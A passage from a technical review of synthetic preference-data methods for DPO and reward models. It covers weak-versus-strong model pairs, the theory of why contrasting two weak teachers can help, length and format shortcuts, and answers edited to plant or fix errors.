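| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
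| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings. DPO trained it to prefer more headings without limiting the number to three, so the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reversed the effect, and training on pairs with no difference left the model almost unchanged. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can greatly exaggerate a formatting habit that doesn't help the reader.

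A second experiment, on general quality, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to favour its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. These differences are small but in the expected direction. In the DPO formula, the chosen distribution is roughly the reference model itself, so training moves the model away from whatever the weaker model does more often.

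The full recipe starts from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 that had finished SFT but not preference training. The original Tülu 3 data used answers from strong models, including some with 70 billion parameters, and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judging. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and replaced the rest:

1. They removed duplicate prompts, which left 264,806.
2. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, wrote one answer to each prompt. These became the chosen answers.
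3. Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, the next smaller model in the family, wrote the rejected answers.
4. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the pairs with DPO for one pass, trying several learning rates, two values of β and several dataset sizes, and kept the best of five random seeds.

Generating the answers took about 6% of the computation that the original data needed. The DPO loss divided each log-ratio by the length of the answer, so the β values of 5 and 10 look much larger than usual. On a 200-token answer, β = 10 has the same effect as β = 0.05 in the ordinary loss.

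| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover eleven benchmarks. A lead of 0.4 over the original data is too small to mean much after so much tuning, but the cheap pairs clearly matched that data. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another Allen Institute model, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its original preference data. The institute later used the recipe for part of Olmo 3's data.

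An average score can hide benchmarks on which the chosen answers were strong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and Tülu-3-8B-SFT only 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 could reflect good answers as well as a useful contrast. The results on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, are better evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen scored 64.0 there, below Tülu's 71.3, yet training on Qwen's answers raised Tülu's score to 78.6.

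GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of answer pairs. For these two models, when Geng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers, the average was 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size-based labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels also wrote answers about 200 characters longer on AlpacaEval 2, perhaps because GPT-4o favoured longer answers.

Size is a poor guide to some qualities, however. Qwen 2.5 3B was easier than the 1.5B model to trick into answering harmful requests, scoring 57.6 against 71.1 on resisting such attempts. Labels that preferred the 3B model's answers therefore favoured the weaker model on this quality, and training Tülu on them lowered its own score from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the shared prompts may explain much of the fall.

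Two later projects support the recipe on harder tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from NVIDIA to prefer solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model to those by a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. It improved on mathematics about as much as it did when trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the reasoning model worse.

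Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from three model families and tested it on reasoning. All three raised its average, from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2. When they checked the labels against known answers, only about a fifth of pairs had one right and one wrong answer. Among those, the larger model was right 66% of the time on reasoning and 84% to 89% on questions that required searching. Pairs from ZeroSearch, whose models learned to search with a simulated search engine, instead lowered Qwen3-8B's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points, and pairs from SSRL, a self-play method, failed in a similar way. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models had trained on simulations of different difficulty and so differed in more than skill.

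### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect is possible in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each model uses a single direction in d-dimensional space to sort points into two classes. Its error rate is the angle between its direction and the correct one, divided by 180 degrees. A student that is right 80% of the time is 36 degrees off, and two teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time are 54 and 72 degrees off.

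Both teachers label every point, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label. Points on which the teachers agree have no effect. On average, the other points move the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length 1.

Each of these directions has a part that points towards the correct answer and a part at right angles to it, which represents the teacher's errors. The size of the correct part is the cosine of the angle between the teacher's direction and the correct one: 0.59 for the better teacher and 0.31 for the worse. Subtracting the worse teacher's direction from the better one's leaves a correct part of 0.28, which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. Subtraction also cancels any errors the teachers share, but it leaves the errors they don't share, which can do harm.

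The theorem says that training can improve the student if

(c − r)(1 − s²) − s × overlap > 0

Here s, c and r are the cosines for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. It is positive if the better teacher shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse teacher does. In the example, the first term is 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.096, and s is 0.81, so the overlap must stay below about 0.12.

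If the teachers' errors point in random directions, a large overlap is unlikely, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In the example, the overlap is typically about 0.73/√d in size, where d is the number of dimensions. That is 0.07 for 100 dimensions and 0.016 for 2,000. Geng and colleagues prove that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would help.

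The result concerns the direction of the first training steps and gives little guidance on how long to train. If the errors in the example don't overlap at all, stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training indefinitely would align the student with the difference between the teachers and reduce its accuracy to about 57%, worse than either teacher. The simplified loss also lacks DPO's reference model and the weight that shrinks once a pair is in the right order, so these numbers don't apply to language models.

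The assumption of random errors is harder to defend. Language models learn from similar text and often from each other's answers, so a student may well share habits with the larger teacher. A habit that distinguishes the two teachers can cause trouble even if it doesn't resemble the student's errors, because it recurs across pairs and moves the student further in the wrong direction as training continues.

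### What a fixed pair gives away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how visible such habits are. Suppose that a feature an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, appears in 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones, and that the two models write independently. Someone who sees only this feature guesses that the answer with the list is the chosen one, and guesses at random if both answers have a list or neither does.

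| Which answers have a list? | Probability | Chance of guessing correctly | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | ½ | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | ½ | 0.07 |

The guess is right 75% of the time. For a feature with share p among the chosen answers and q among the rejected ones, the same sum is

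p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

If the feature is more common among the rejected answers, the guesser treats it as a sign of rejection instead, so the general formula is ½ + |p − q|/2.

The formula applies to correctness too. If the larger model is right 70% of the time and the smaller one 50%, correctness predicts the label only 60% of the time. The list would then predict the label better than correctness, the quality the developer cares about, and would be far easier for a model to detect. The same is true of habits that are harder to see, such as flattering the user.

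Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, since p and q stay the same. Averaging over all prompts can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses a heading in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its coding answers, while the smaller model uses it in 40% and 60% respectively. With equal numbers of each prompt type, both models use the heading half the time overall, so it seems not to predict the label. Within each subject, however, it predicts the label with 75% accuracy, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from code.

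Curci and colleagues started with the preference dataset for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of a fixed pair of models, always labelling the larger model's answer as chosen. They tried five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the fixed-pair data changed it by an average of −0.14 points, with individual results from −0.88 to +0.67.

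The answers were easy to tell apart. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, and Gemma's larger model wrote the longer answer in 87%, whereas the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs showed no such pattern. For two pairs of models, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on eleven formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems. It ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and every time for the other.

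During training, models also learned to order the fixed pairs about 27% more accurately than the original ones, without scoring better on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as the models learning the shortcut. That is plausible, but pairs with a wider quality gap or cleaner labels would also be easier to order. Length alone does not explain the results either. OLMo2-1B-SFT did best with the two Qwen3 pairs, whose answers differed greatly in length, and worst with an OLMo 2 pair, whose answers were similar in length.

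### Does a larger pool of generators help?

If chosen answers come from many models, and each model's answers are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, the models' habits partly cancel. For example, a model that often writes lists may write the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in the next. Curci and colleagues show that the accuracy then depends on the average of p − q over the whole pool. For the habits to cancel, the mixture has to vary within each subject, and the habit can't be linked to quality. If better models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

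They tested this with nine models and no judge. Size doesn't reliably rank models from different families, so they sorted the nine into three tiers by their scores on mathematics, instruction following and coding. For each prompt, they randomly drew two tiers and one model from each, then treated the answer from the higher tier as the preferred one. The table gives the average change over seven benchmarks.

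| Model trained | Original data with a judge | Average of five fixed pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The larger pool closed a third or slightly more of the gap with the judged data for two models, about a sixth for another, and none for Mistral. It beat the best fixed pair, not just the average one, for only two of the four models. Most of the improvement was in following instructions. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.11 points on instruction following but lost 3.11 on school mathematics.

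This experiment changed the strength of the models that wrote the rejected answers, as well as the number of models. In two thirds of the pool's pairs, the rejected answer came from one of the three weakest models, which scored between 31% and 41% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Every model being trained scored at least 45%. In three of the five fixed pairs, the rejected answers came from models that scored 67% or more, well above all the models being trained. The pool may have helped partly because training no longer taught models to avoid answers better than their own.

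Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that mixing pairs isn't enough. Training Qwen3-8B on all three families together gave a reasoning average of 74.9, about the same as the mean of the three separate results and below the best of them, 77.2. But the larger model always wrote the chosen answer in their mixture, so habits common to larger models could not cancel out. Training on each family separately and then merging the three sets of changes gave 79.3.

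### Why the results differ

Geng and colleagues found that data from a fixed pair of models matched judged data from many models, but Curci and colleagues found that it fell far short. The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the difference, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT gained about nine points with either kind of data on versions of the four benchmarks that Curci and colleagues used for OLMo2-1B-SFT. The prompts probably don't explain it either, since Geng and colleagues repeated their result with OLMo 2's prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model.

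The strength of the rejected answers is a more likely explanation. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 76.0 on GSM8K, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which wrote its rejected answers, scored 66.2. OLMo2-1B-SFT scored 51.9, but two of its five fixed pairs took their rejected answers from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a finished version of the same model, which scored 67.5. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT to avoid those answers may have pushed it away from the improvements it needed. Geng and colleagues also saw losses when both answers came from models much stronger than the student.

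The models being trained also differed. Geng and colleagues used two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had only been through SFT. Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT and six released chat models, and the chat models may have had less left to learn. Three of the six were also smaller than Geng's models, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen1.5-7B-Chat lost 2.99 points with a Qwen3 pair but gained 1.14 from the judged data.

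Differences in training settings could explain some of the rest. Curci and colleagues made 1,000 updates of 128 pairs each, while Geng and colleagues made at least 3,000 updates of 32 pairs. Fixed pairs were also very sensitive to the learning rate. In their first experiments, the lowest rate Curci and colleagues tried was 1 × 10⁻⁷. It was often the best, so an even lower rate might have done better. They later went down to 1 × 10⁻⁸ for some of the pairs. Geng and colleagues tuned more heavily and reported the best of five seeds, which favours their result but is unlikely to account for six points.

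Finally, the answers differed in length. In Geng and colleagues' data, the rejected answers were longer on average, 777 tokens against 709, possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that hit the limit, and in their Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs the chosen answer was usually the longer one. A student would therefore learn opposite preferences about length from the two datasets. Neither team trained on the other's pair of models, so nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement comes from the answers and how much from the students.

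## How does a language model edit one answer to make the other?

A language model can rewrite a finished answer to make it worse or better, so the developer knows which version should be better without asking a judge. The two versions differ mainly where the model changed something. Pairs from two different models or prompts don't need a judge either, but their answers are written separately and usually differ in length, layout, wording and content, and the label applies to all of these differences together.

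One good answer to the bread question is "Its starch slowly recrystallises and the crumb turns firm; warming the loaf reverses some of this." An editor told to plant one factual error might replace "warming" with "chilling". The result reads just as well but is wrong, because cold speeds up staling. Both versions have 16 words and the same technical tone, so a preference for long or technical answers can't explain the label. The two versions share 14 of the 16 different words they use between them. A separately written answer, "It dries out, so keep it in the fridge", shares only one of 22 with the good answer.

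DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two answers, and each is a sum over tokens. The answers are identical until one says "warming" and the other "chilling", so the terms for the earlier tokens cancel in the DPO loss. The terms for those two words remain. The words after them are the same in both answers but follow different text, so their terms cancel only roughly. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the word that makes the answer right or wrong. A drawback of near-identical answers is likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the chosen answer along with that of the rejected one.

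### Making a good answer worse

In 2024, Meta made preference pairs by adding errors to correct answers when it trained its Llama 3 models to read images. A language model took good answers from the SFT data and inserted subtle but meaningful mistakes, such as a different object, a wrong attribute or a calculation error. The original became the chosen answer and the edited copy the rejected one. The editing model received only the text, which was enough because changing "three dogs" to "four dogs" makes a correct description wrong.

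For the reward model, Meta introduced errors by changing words and numbers that described the image. The original and edited answers are about equally fluent, so a reward model has to use the image to tell them apart. Meta combined the edited pairs with human comparisons and with answers left over from sampling, so its results don't show how much the edited pairs contributed.

An edit can also isolate a fault that a check of the final answer would miss. *From Proof to Program* (2025) deals with models that solve mathematics problems by running code and then rely on the output instead of reasoning. The researchers took correct solutions and picked the two longest passages of explanation that followed a block of code. GPT-4.1 rewrote each passage twice to introduce the fault, and the researchers kept only rewrites that preserved the intermediate and final results. Both solutions in a pair are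 therefore correct, but the rejected one explains less. They then trained GPT-4.1 itself, so the rejected passages were in its own style.

In *SaFeR-ToolKit*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) added faults to a model's safety reasoning. They trained models that answer questions about images to first write out a series of named checks, such as reading any text in the picture or predicting possible harm. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the good examples, then damaged each in one of five ways, chosen at random.

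| Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Omission | A necessary check is missing |
| Unsuitable check | The check doesn't fit the task |
| Mismatch | A check does something other than what its name suggests |
| False content | A check contains invented or incorrect facts |
| Broken chain | Consecutive checks contradict each other |

This produced 3,000 damaged examples, but none of them went into the final pairs. Xu and colleagues used them to fine-tune a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to write faulty reasoning. That model then wrote the rejected answers for 18,654 pairs from only the image and question. This is cheaper than having Gemini edit every example, but it loses the main benefit of editing because the rejected answer is no longer an edited copy of the chosen one. The pair instead reflects every difference between Gemini and a 3-billion-parameter model.

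After SFT, DPO on these pairs raised the share of answers with the top safety score from 65.9% to 70.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 73.2% to 77.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The share with the top helpfulness score rose from 50.4% to 58.0% for the smaller model and from 61.6% to 73.2% for the larger. GPT-5-mini graded the answers. Xu and colleagues compared stages of training but not ways of making the rejected answers, so the gains may come as much from Gemini's good examples as from the five kinds of fault.

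### Making a weak answer better

Editing an answer to improve it goes back at least to Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In the method's first stage, a language model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle, and revises it. Anthropic used the revised answers for SFT, but an answer and its revision also form a natural preference pair.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLAIR, a method that creates preference pairs by revising answers. The model being trained, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes an answer. GPT-4 Turbo then revises it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging, while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision becomes the chosen one.

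In one of their examples, a user gives a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. The original answer counts two Parisian restaurants at one point and three at another. The revision corrects the first count and keeps the outline, but it also drops a closing question to the user and adds a percentage and praise of Paris as a "culinary capital", so the two answers differ in more than the correction.

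To measure how closely the two answers in a pair matched, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. The first was CLAIR. For the second, GPT-4 Turbo ranked two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The third used existing judge-ranked answers by other models from UltraFeedback. The fourth paired the Llama answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, which was always the chosen answer. They compared the answers by token overlap and edit distance. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both answers, divided by the number that occur in either. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one answer into the other.

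| Pairs | Token overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over the original (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 |
| Judge-ranked answers from the model being trained | 39% | 1,258 |
| Judge-ranked answers from other models | 18% | 1,203 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the original | 24% | 1,607 |

CLAIR does best on both measures, but it only narrowly beats pairs of answers sampled from the same model. In a typical CLAIR pair, more than half of the distinct tokens occur in only one of the answers, compared with an eighth of the words in the bread example. GPT-4 Turbo therefore rewrote a good deal even when making "minimal" revisions.

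They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset for 18 passes and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model started at about 41%, and GPT-4 Turbo was 17 points ahead. Besides DPO, they tried a loss of their own, APO-zero:

APO-zero loss = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected)), with r(y) = β log[π(y)/ref(y)]

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two r values, so it can decrease even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's likelihood falls further. APO-zero has a separate term for each answer and always pushes the chosen answer's likelihood up. This makes sense when the chosen answer is better than what the model would write, as a revision by a stronger model usually is. The table gives the gain in percentage points at the best of the 18 passes, on two versions of the test.

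| Pairs | DPO, June test | DPO, August test | APO-zero, June test | APO-zero, August test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Judge-ranked, model being trained | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Judge-ranked, other models | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the original | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 |

The headline gain of 7.65 points closes 45% of the gap with GPT-4 Turbo, but it depends on the loss. With plain DPO, the judge-ranked pairs did better than CLAIR on the June test and about equally well on the August one. All these results are also inflated, because each comes from the best of 18 passes, chosen by its score on the test itself. Averaged over all the passes, CLAIR with APO-zero still leads, with gains of 2.93 and 4.39 points. Judge-ranked pairs from the same model averaged at most 1.60 and 3.06, with a different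 version of the loss.

Comparing the first and last rows reveals more about editing. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both, yet with either loss its revisions improved the model and its fresh answers made it worse. The fresh answers were better for imitation, since SFT on them raised the two scores by 2.45 and 5.05 points, compared with 0.65 and 2.70 for SFT on the revisions. They worked less well when contrasted with the model's own answers, presumably because so many of the differences had nothing to do with quality.

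Revision still left some unwanted differences. DPO on the CLAIR pairs made the model's answers 966 characters longer on average, compared with 341 for judge-ranked pairs from the same model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the editor not to make answers longer. On the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, the best CLAIR model gained 5.1 points, while the best model trained on judge-ranked pairs gained 7.6.

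### Writing the second answer to order

CLAIR always improves an answer and Llama 3's planted errors always make one worse, so within each method the edited text is always on the same side of the pair. A model could therefore learn to recognise the editor's style and ignore the content. RMBoost, the method of Shen and colleagues, allows edits in both directions. A language model writes a first answer, and the developers then decide whether the second should be better or worse. The model is given the prompt, the first answer, that decision and a list of defined qualities, such as helpfulness and relevance, and writes the second answer to match. If the developers choose "better" and "worse" equally often, the order in which the answers were written doesn't predict their labels.

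Shen and colleagues describe a trade-off. If a model writes both answers normally, they resemble the answers the reward model will later score, but the judge that labels them makes mistakes. Instructing the model how to write the second answer makes the label more reliable but the answer less typical. Editing helps if it reduces labelling errors enough to outweigh this shift in the kind of answer.

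To test this, they used Google's PaLM 2-L to make preference pairs with four methods, then trained four small reward models on each method's pairs. The table gives the reward models' average accuracy on held-out pairs from three existing datasets.

| How PaLM 2-L made the training pairs | Question answering | UltraFeedback | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge ranks two answers | 56.2% | 68.5% | 66.5% |
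| Best and worst of several answers | 58.4% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Contrasting prompts | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.2% |
| RMBoost | 60.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |

RMBoost beat the pairs from a simple judge in all twelve comparisons, by between one and twelve points. It beat contrasting prompts by only half a point on average, and lost to them in four of twelve comparisons. The question-answering test has 1,272 pairs, so each accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about 1.4 points. These results support deciding in advance which answer should be better, but they give little evidence about whether the second answer should build on the first. RMBoost also used about 30% more tokens than contrasting prompts, because the model has to read the first answer before it writes the second.

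The list of qualities seems to matter more. For one of the four reward models, Shen and colleagues added RMBoost pairs to each dataset's original pairs. This raised accuracy from 63.7% to 68.0% on question answering, from 79.7% to 90.2% on UltraFeedback and from 74.6% to 77.3% on summaries. When they replaced the defined qualities with a general request for a good or bad answer, accuracy on question answering fell back to 63.7%, and accuracy on the other two datasets fell by about two points. A model asked simply for a worse answer may keep making the same few changes, whereas a list pushes it towards different faults.

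In another experiment, the chosen answer came from the SFT data and the model generated only a worse copy. Accuracy rose slightly on question answering, to 68.8%, and by two points on summaries, but fell by about a point on UltraFeedback. A developer with good SFT data can therefore turn it into preference pairs by generating one worse answer per prompt.

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) edit the question instead of the answer. A language model first answers the user's question normally. It then modifies the question into a closely related one with a different meaning, and answers that as well as it can. The second answer becomes the rejected answer to the original question. For "Why does bread go stale?", the modified question might be "Why does bread go mouldy?", and the rejected answer would be a clear, accurate paragraph about mould spores whose only fault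 is that it answers a different question.

The researchers used the pairs to train a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For each pair, the current judge produced 15 assessments, and the researchers kept one that reached the intended verdict or dropped the pair if none did. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the assessments they kept, used the improved judge to assess the pairs again, and repeated the process. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after the first round and 88.3% after the fifth, with no human labels. The same base model trained for one round on 10,000 human-labelled examples reached 85.6%.

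Asking the model directly for a bad answer, with the same questions and training procedure, gave 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for answers to modified questions. Both are well above the starting point of 75.4%. The gap is probably because an answer written to be bad is usually obviously bad, so the judge can recognise it without reading the question closely. To reject a good answer to the wrong question, the judge has to compare the answer with the question.

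RewardBench may exaggerate the advantage, though. Most of the improvement over five rounds came from two categories, safety and Chat-Hard, and accuracy on Chat-Hard rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Some Chat-Hard pairs are built in the same way, with a rejected answer that addresses a related but different question. On MT-Bench, where people compared ordinary chatbot answers, agreement with the human verdicts rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. On HelpSteer2, another human-labelled set, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The method clearly teaches a judge to notice whether an answer fits the question, but it seems to help less when both answers fit.

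### When the rejected answer suits another prompt

An answer about mould can be a bad answer to a question about staling and still be a good answer to a question about mould. DPO compares answers to a single prompt, so in theory the label applies only to that prompt. But the same network handles every prompt, so training it to make an answer less likely for one prompt can make that answer less likely for others. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, argue that correction data has this side effect. Suppose a user asks for exactly two bullet points and the model writes three. The correction should be preferred for this prompt, but training that only rejects the three-bullet answer may also make the model less likely to write three bullets for a user who wants them.

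To fix this, they used each pair twice. They began with 2,000 prompts containing requirements that a program can check, and sampled three answers to each from Qwen3-4B. If an answer met only some of the requirements, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a hint and Qwen revised its answer. They accepted the revision only if it passed every check. This gave 1,443 ordinary pairs, with the revision as the chosen answer.

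For suitable failures, Gemini then wrote a new prompt that the failed answer satisfies. Under this prompt, the failed answer becomes the chosen one and the correction becomes the rejected one. Gemini left out answers with factual errors, faulty logic or unsafe content, since these shouldn't be preferred under any prompt. Only 316 failures yielded a candidate pair, and 282 of these pairs passed a final check. In a blind test on 200 held-out examples, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the reversed preference 99% of the time.

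Wang and colleagues used DPO to train one model with these reverse pairs and one without, then tested both on 146 held-out examples. Under the original prompts, both models ranked the correction above the failed answer at least 99% of the time. Under the new prompts, where the failed answer should win, the model trained only on corrections ranked the two correctly in 6.8% of cases, compared with 62.3% for the model trained with reverse pairs. Adding 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs instead left accuracy at 6.8%. Mechanically reversing the violated requirements, without working out what the failed answer achieves, gave 32.9%.

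These percentages use DPO's own score, which is relative to the reference model. A figure of 6.8% therefore means that training pushed the model the wrong way in nearly every case, but it doesn't show how often the model would write the wrong answer. Even with the reverse pairs, the average margin in favour of the right answer was just above zero, so the reverse pairs mostly cancelled the unwanted shift and did little to create a preference for the right answer.

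The effect on ordinary benchmarks is smaller. IFBench, like IFEval, tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and Multi-IF extends this to three-turn conversations in eight languages. For the last column, Wang and colleagues kept the reverse pairs but shuffled their prompts, so the prompts no longer matched the answers.

| Test | Before DPO | Corrections only | With reverse pairs | With shuffled reverse pairs |
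|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 87.2 | 87.4 | 90.3 | 88.3 |
| IFBench | 33.6 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| Multi-IF, first turn | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 87.6 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.5 | 68.3 |

Training on corrections alone improved performance on the first turn of a conversation but hurt it by the third. Adding the reverse pairs undid this damage. Shuffled pairs, whose labels made no sense, still undid about two-thirds of it, so part of the benefit seems to come from restraining DPO in general. Across three seeds, the average IFEval gain over corrections alone was about one point, not the three shown in the table.

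Answer length is another sign that corrections alone pushed the model too far. On IFBench, average length rose from 1,584 tokens before DPO to 5,920 after training on corrections alone, but only to 2,565 when the reverse pairs were used as well. Adding reverse pairs would also suit the data in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, because the rejected answer in every pair is a right answer to the modified question.

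### What editing can get wrong

A planted error may be one that the model rarely or never makes. Suppose that out of 10,000 answers, a model recommends chilling a loaf to soften it in one, but attributes staling to drying in 3,000. Eliminating the second mistake would improve 3,000 times as many answers as eliminating the first. An editor that invents errors without looking at the model's own output may produce data that mostly targets rare mistakes like the first.

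*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) trains models to extract lists of items from text. Where possible, its rejected answers contain real mistakes made by Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. The pipeline keeps only answers that omit an item, add a false one or replace one with another. Replacements get the largest share because they leave the length of the list unchanged. If no real mistake fits, the pipeline alters the correct answer slightly, and if that fails, it drops the example. A stronger model may make different mistakes from Llama-3.2-1B.

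Sampling finds common errors easily but rarely finds uncommon ones. *SemOPT* (2026) trains a reward model to judge programs that solve optimisation problems. It collects correct and incorrect programs by sampling, then plants specific faults in code to supply the errors that sampling tends to miss.

Planted errors may not teach what the developer wants, even when they match a model's own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted errors into worked multiplications and fine-tuned models on them, to teach the models to notice and fix their own mistakes. The roughly 100,000 planted errors included nearly all the mistakes found in 100 of a fine-tuned model's own faulty solutions, but the models still did not learn to correct themselves. The study used supervised fine-tuning, however, and recognising a bad answer is easier than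 repairing one halfway through, so preference pairs might work better.

An edit can also fail to change the quality of the answer. An editor told to damage the bread answer might replace "slowly recrystallises" with "gradually forms crystals again", which is still correct, or it might fix an existing mistake. The label is then meaningless or wrong, and since the answers differ only in wording, the model learns to prefer one phrase over another. A judge can filter out such pairs, which is an optional last step in RMBoost. Skipping it lowered accuracy by about half a point on question answering and one point on UltraFeedback, and made no difference on summaries. Either few of the edits had failed or the judge was poor at finding those that had.

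Finally, the ratio formula no longer gives the right answer, because an edited answer depends on the original. If w(a) is again the probability that the chosen source writes a, and e(b|a) is the probability that the editor turns a chosen answer a into a rejected answer b, the odds that a is the chosen one are

[w(a) × e(b|a)] / [w(b) × e(a|b)]

If the editor never turns b into a, these odds are infinite, however common a and b are overall. The more general relation from Kim and colleagues can still apply, but it constrains only answers connected by a chain of edits. For instance, if every edit preserves the layout, no pair compares a list with a paragraph. The data then don't determine which of the two the model should prefer, and any change in its preference between them comes from how the network generalises.

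The same dependence can hide an unwanted habit. Suppose 80% of the original answers contain a list, and the editor removes the list from one in ten of these while planting its errors. Lists then appear in 80% of chosen answers and 72% of rejected ones. If the two answers in each pair were independent, then among pairs where only one has a list, the odds that it is the chosen one would be about 1.6 to 1. In the edited pairs, it is always the chosen one. Those pairs also contain the planted error, which may account for the label, so a model trained on them won't necessarily learn to prefer lists. But because the overall averages make the habit look minor, developers need to compare the two answers within each pair and count how often the editor changed something it should have left alone.

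## How do fixed rules and checkers produce pairs?

A developer can use an edit rule to damage an answer known to be good in a set way, such as by deleting an item from a list, and use the damaged copy as the rejected answer. The developer can also run a checker on answers that models wrote, then pair one that passes with one that fails. An edit rule lets the developer choose the error, but models may rarely make that error. The errors a checker catches are ones that models do make, though it misses any kind it doesn't test for.

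A language model can also plant errors (see the previous section), but a fixed rule takes almost no compute to run, and the developer can work out its side effects in advance.

### Damaging a correct answer by rule

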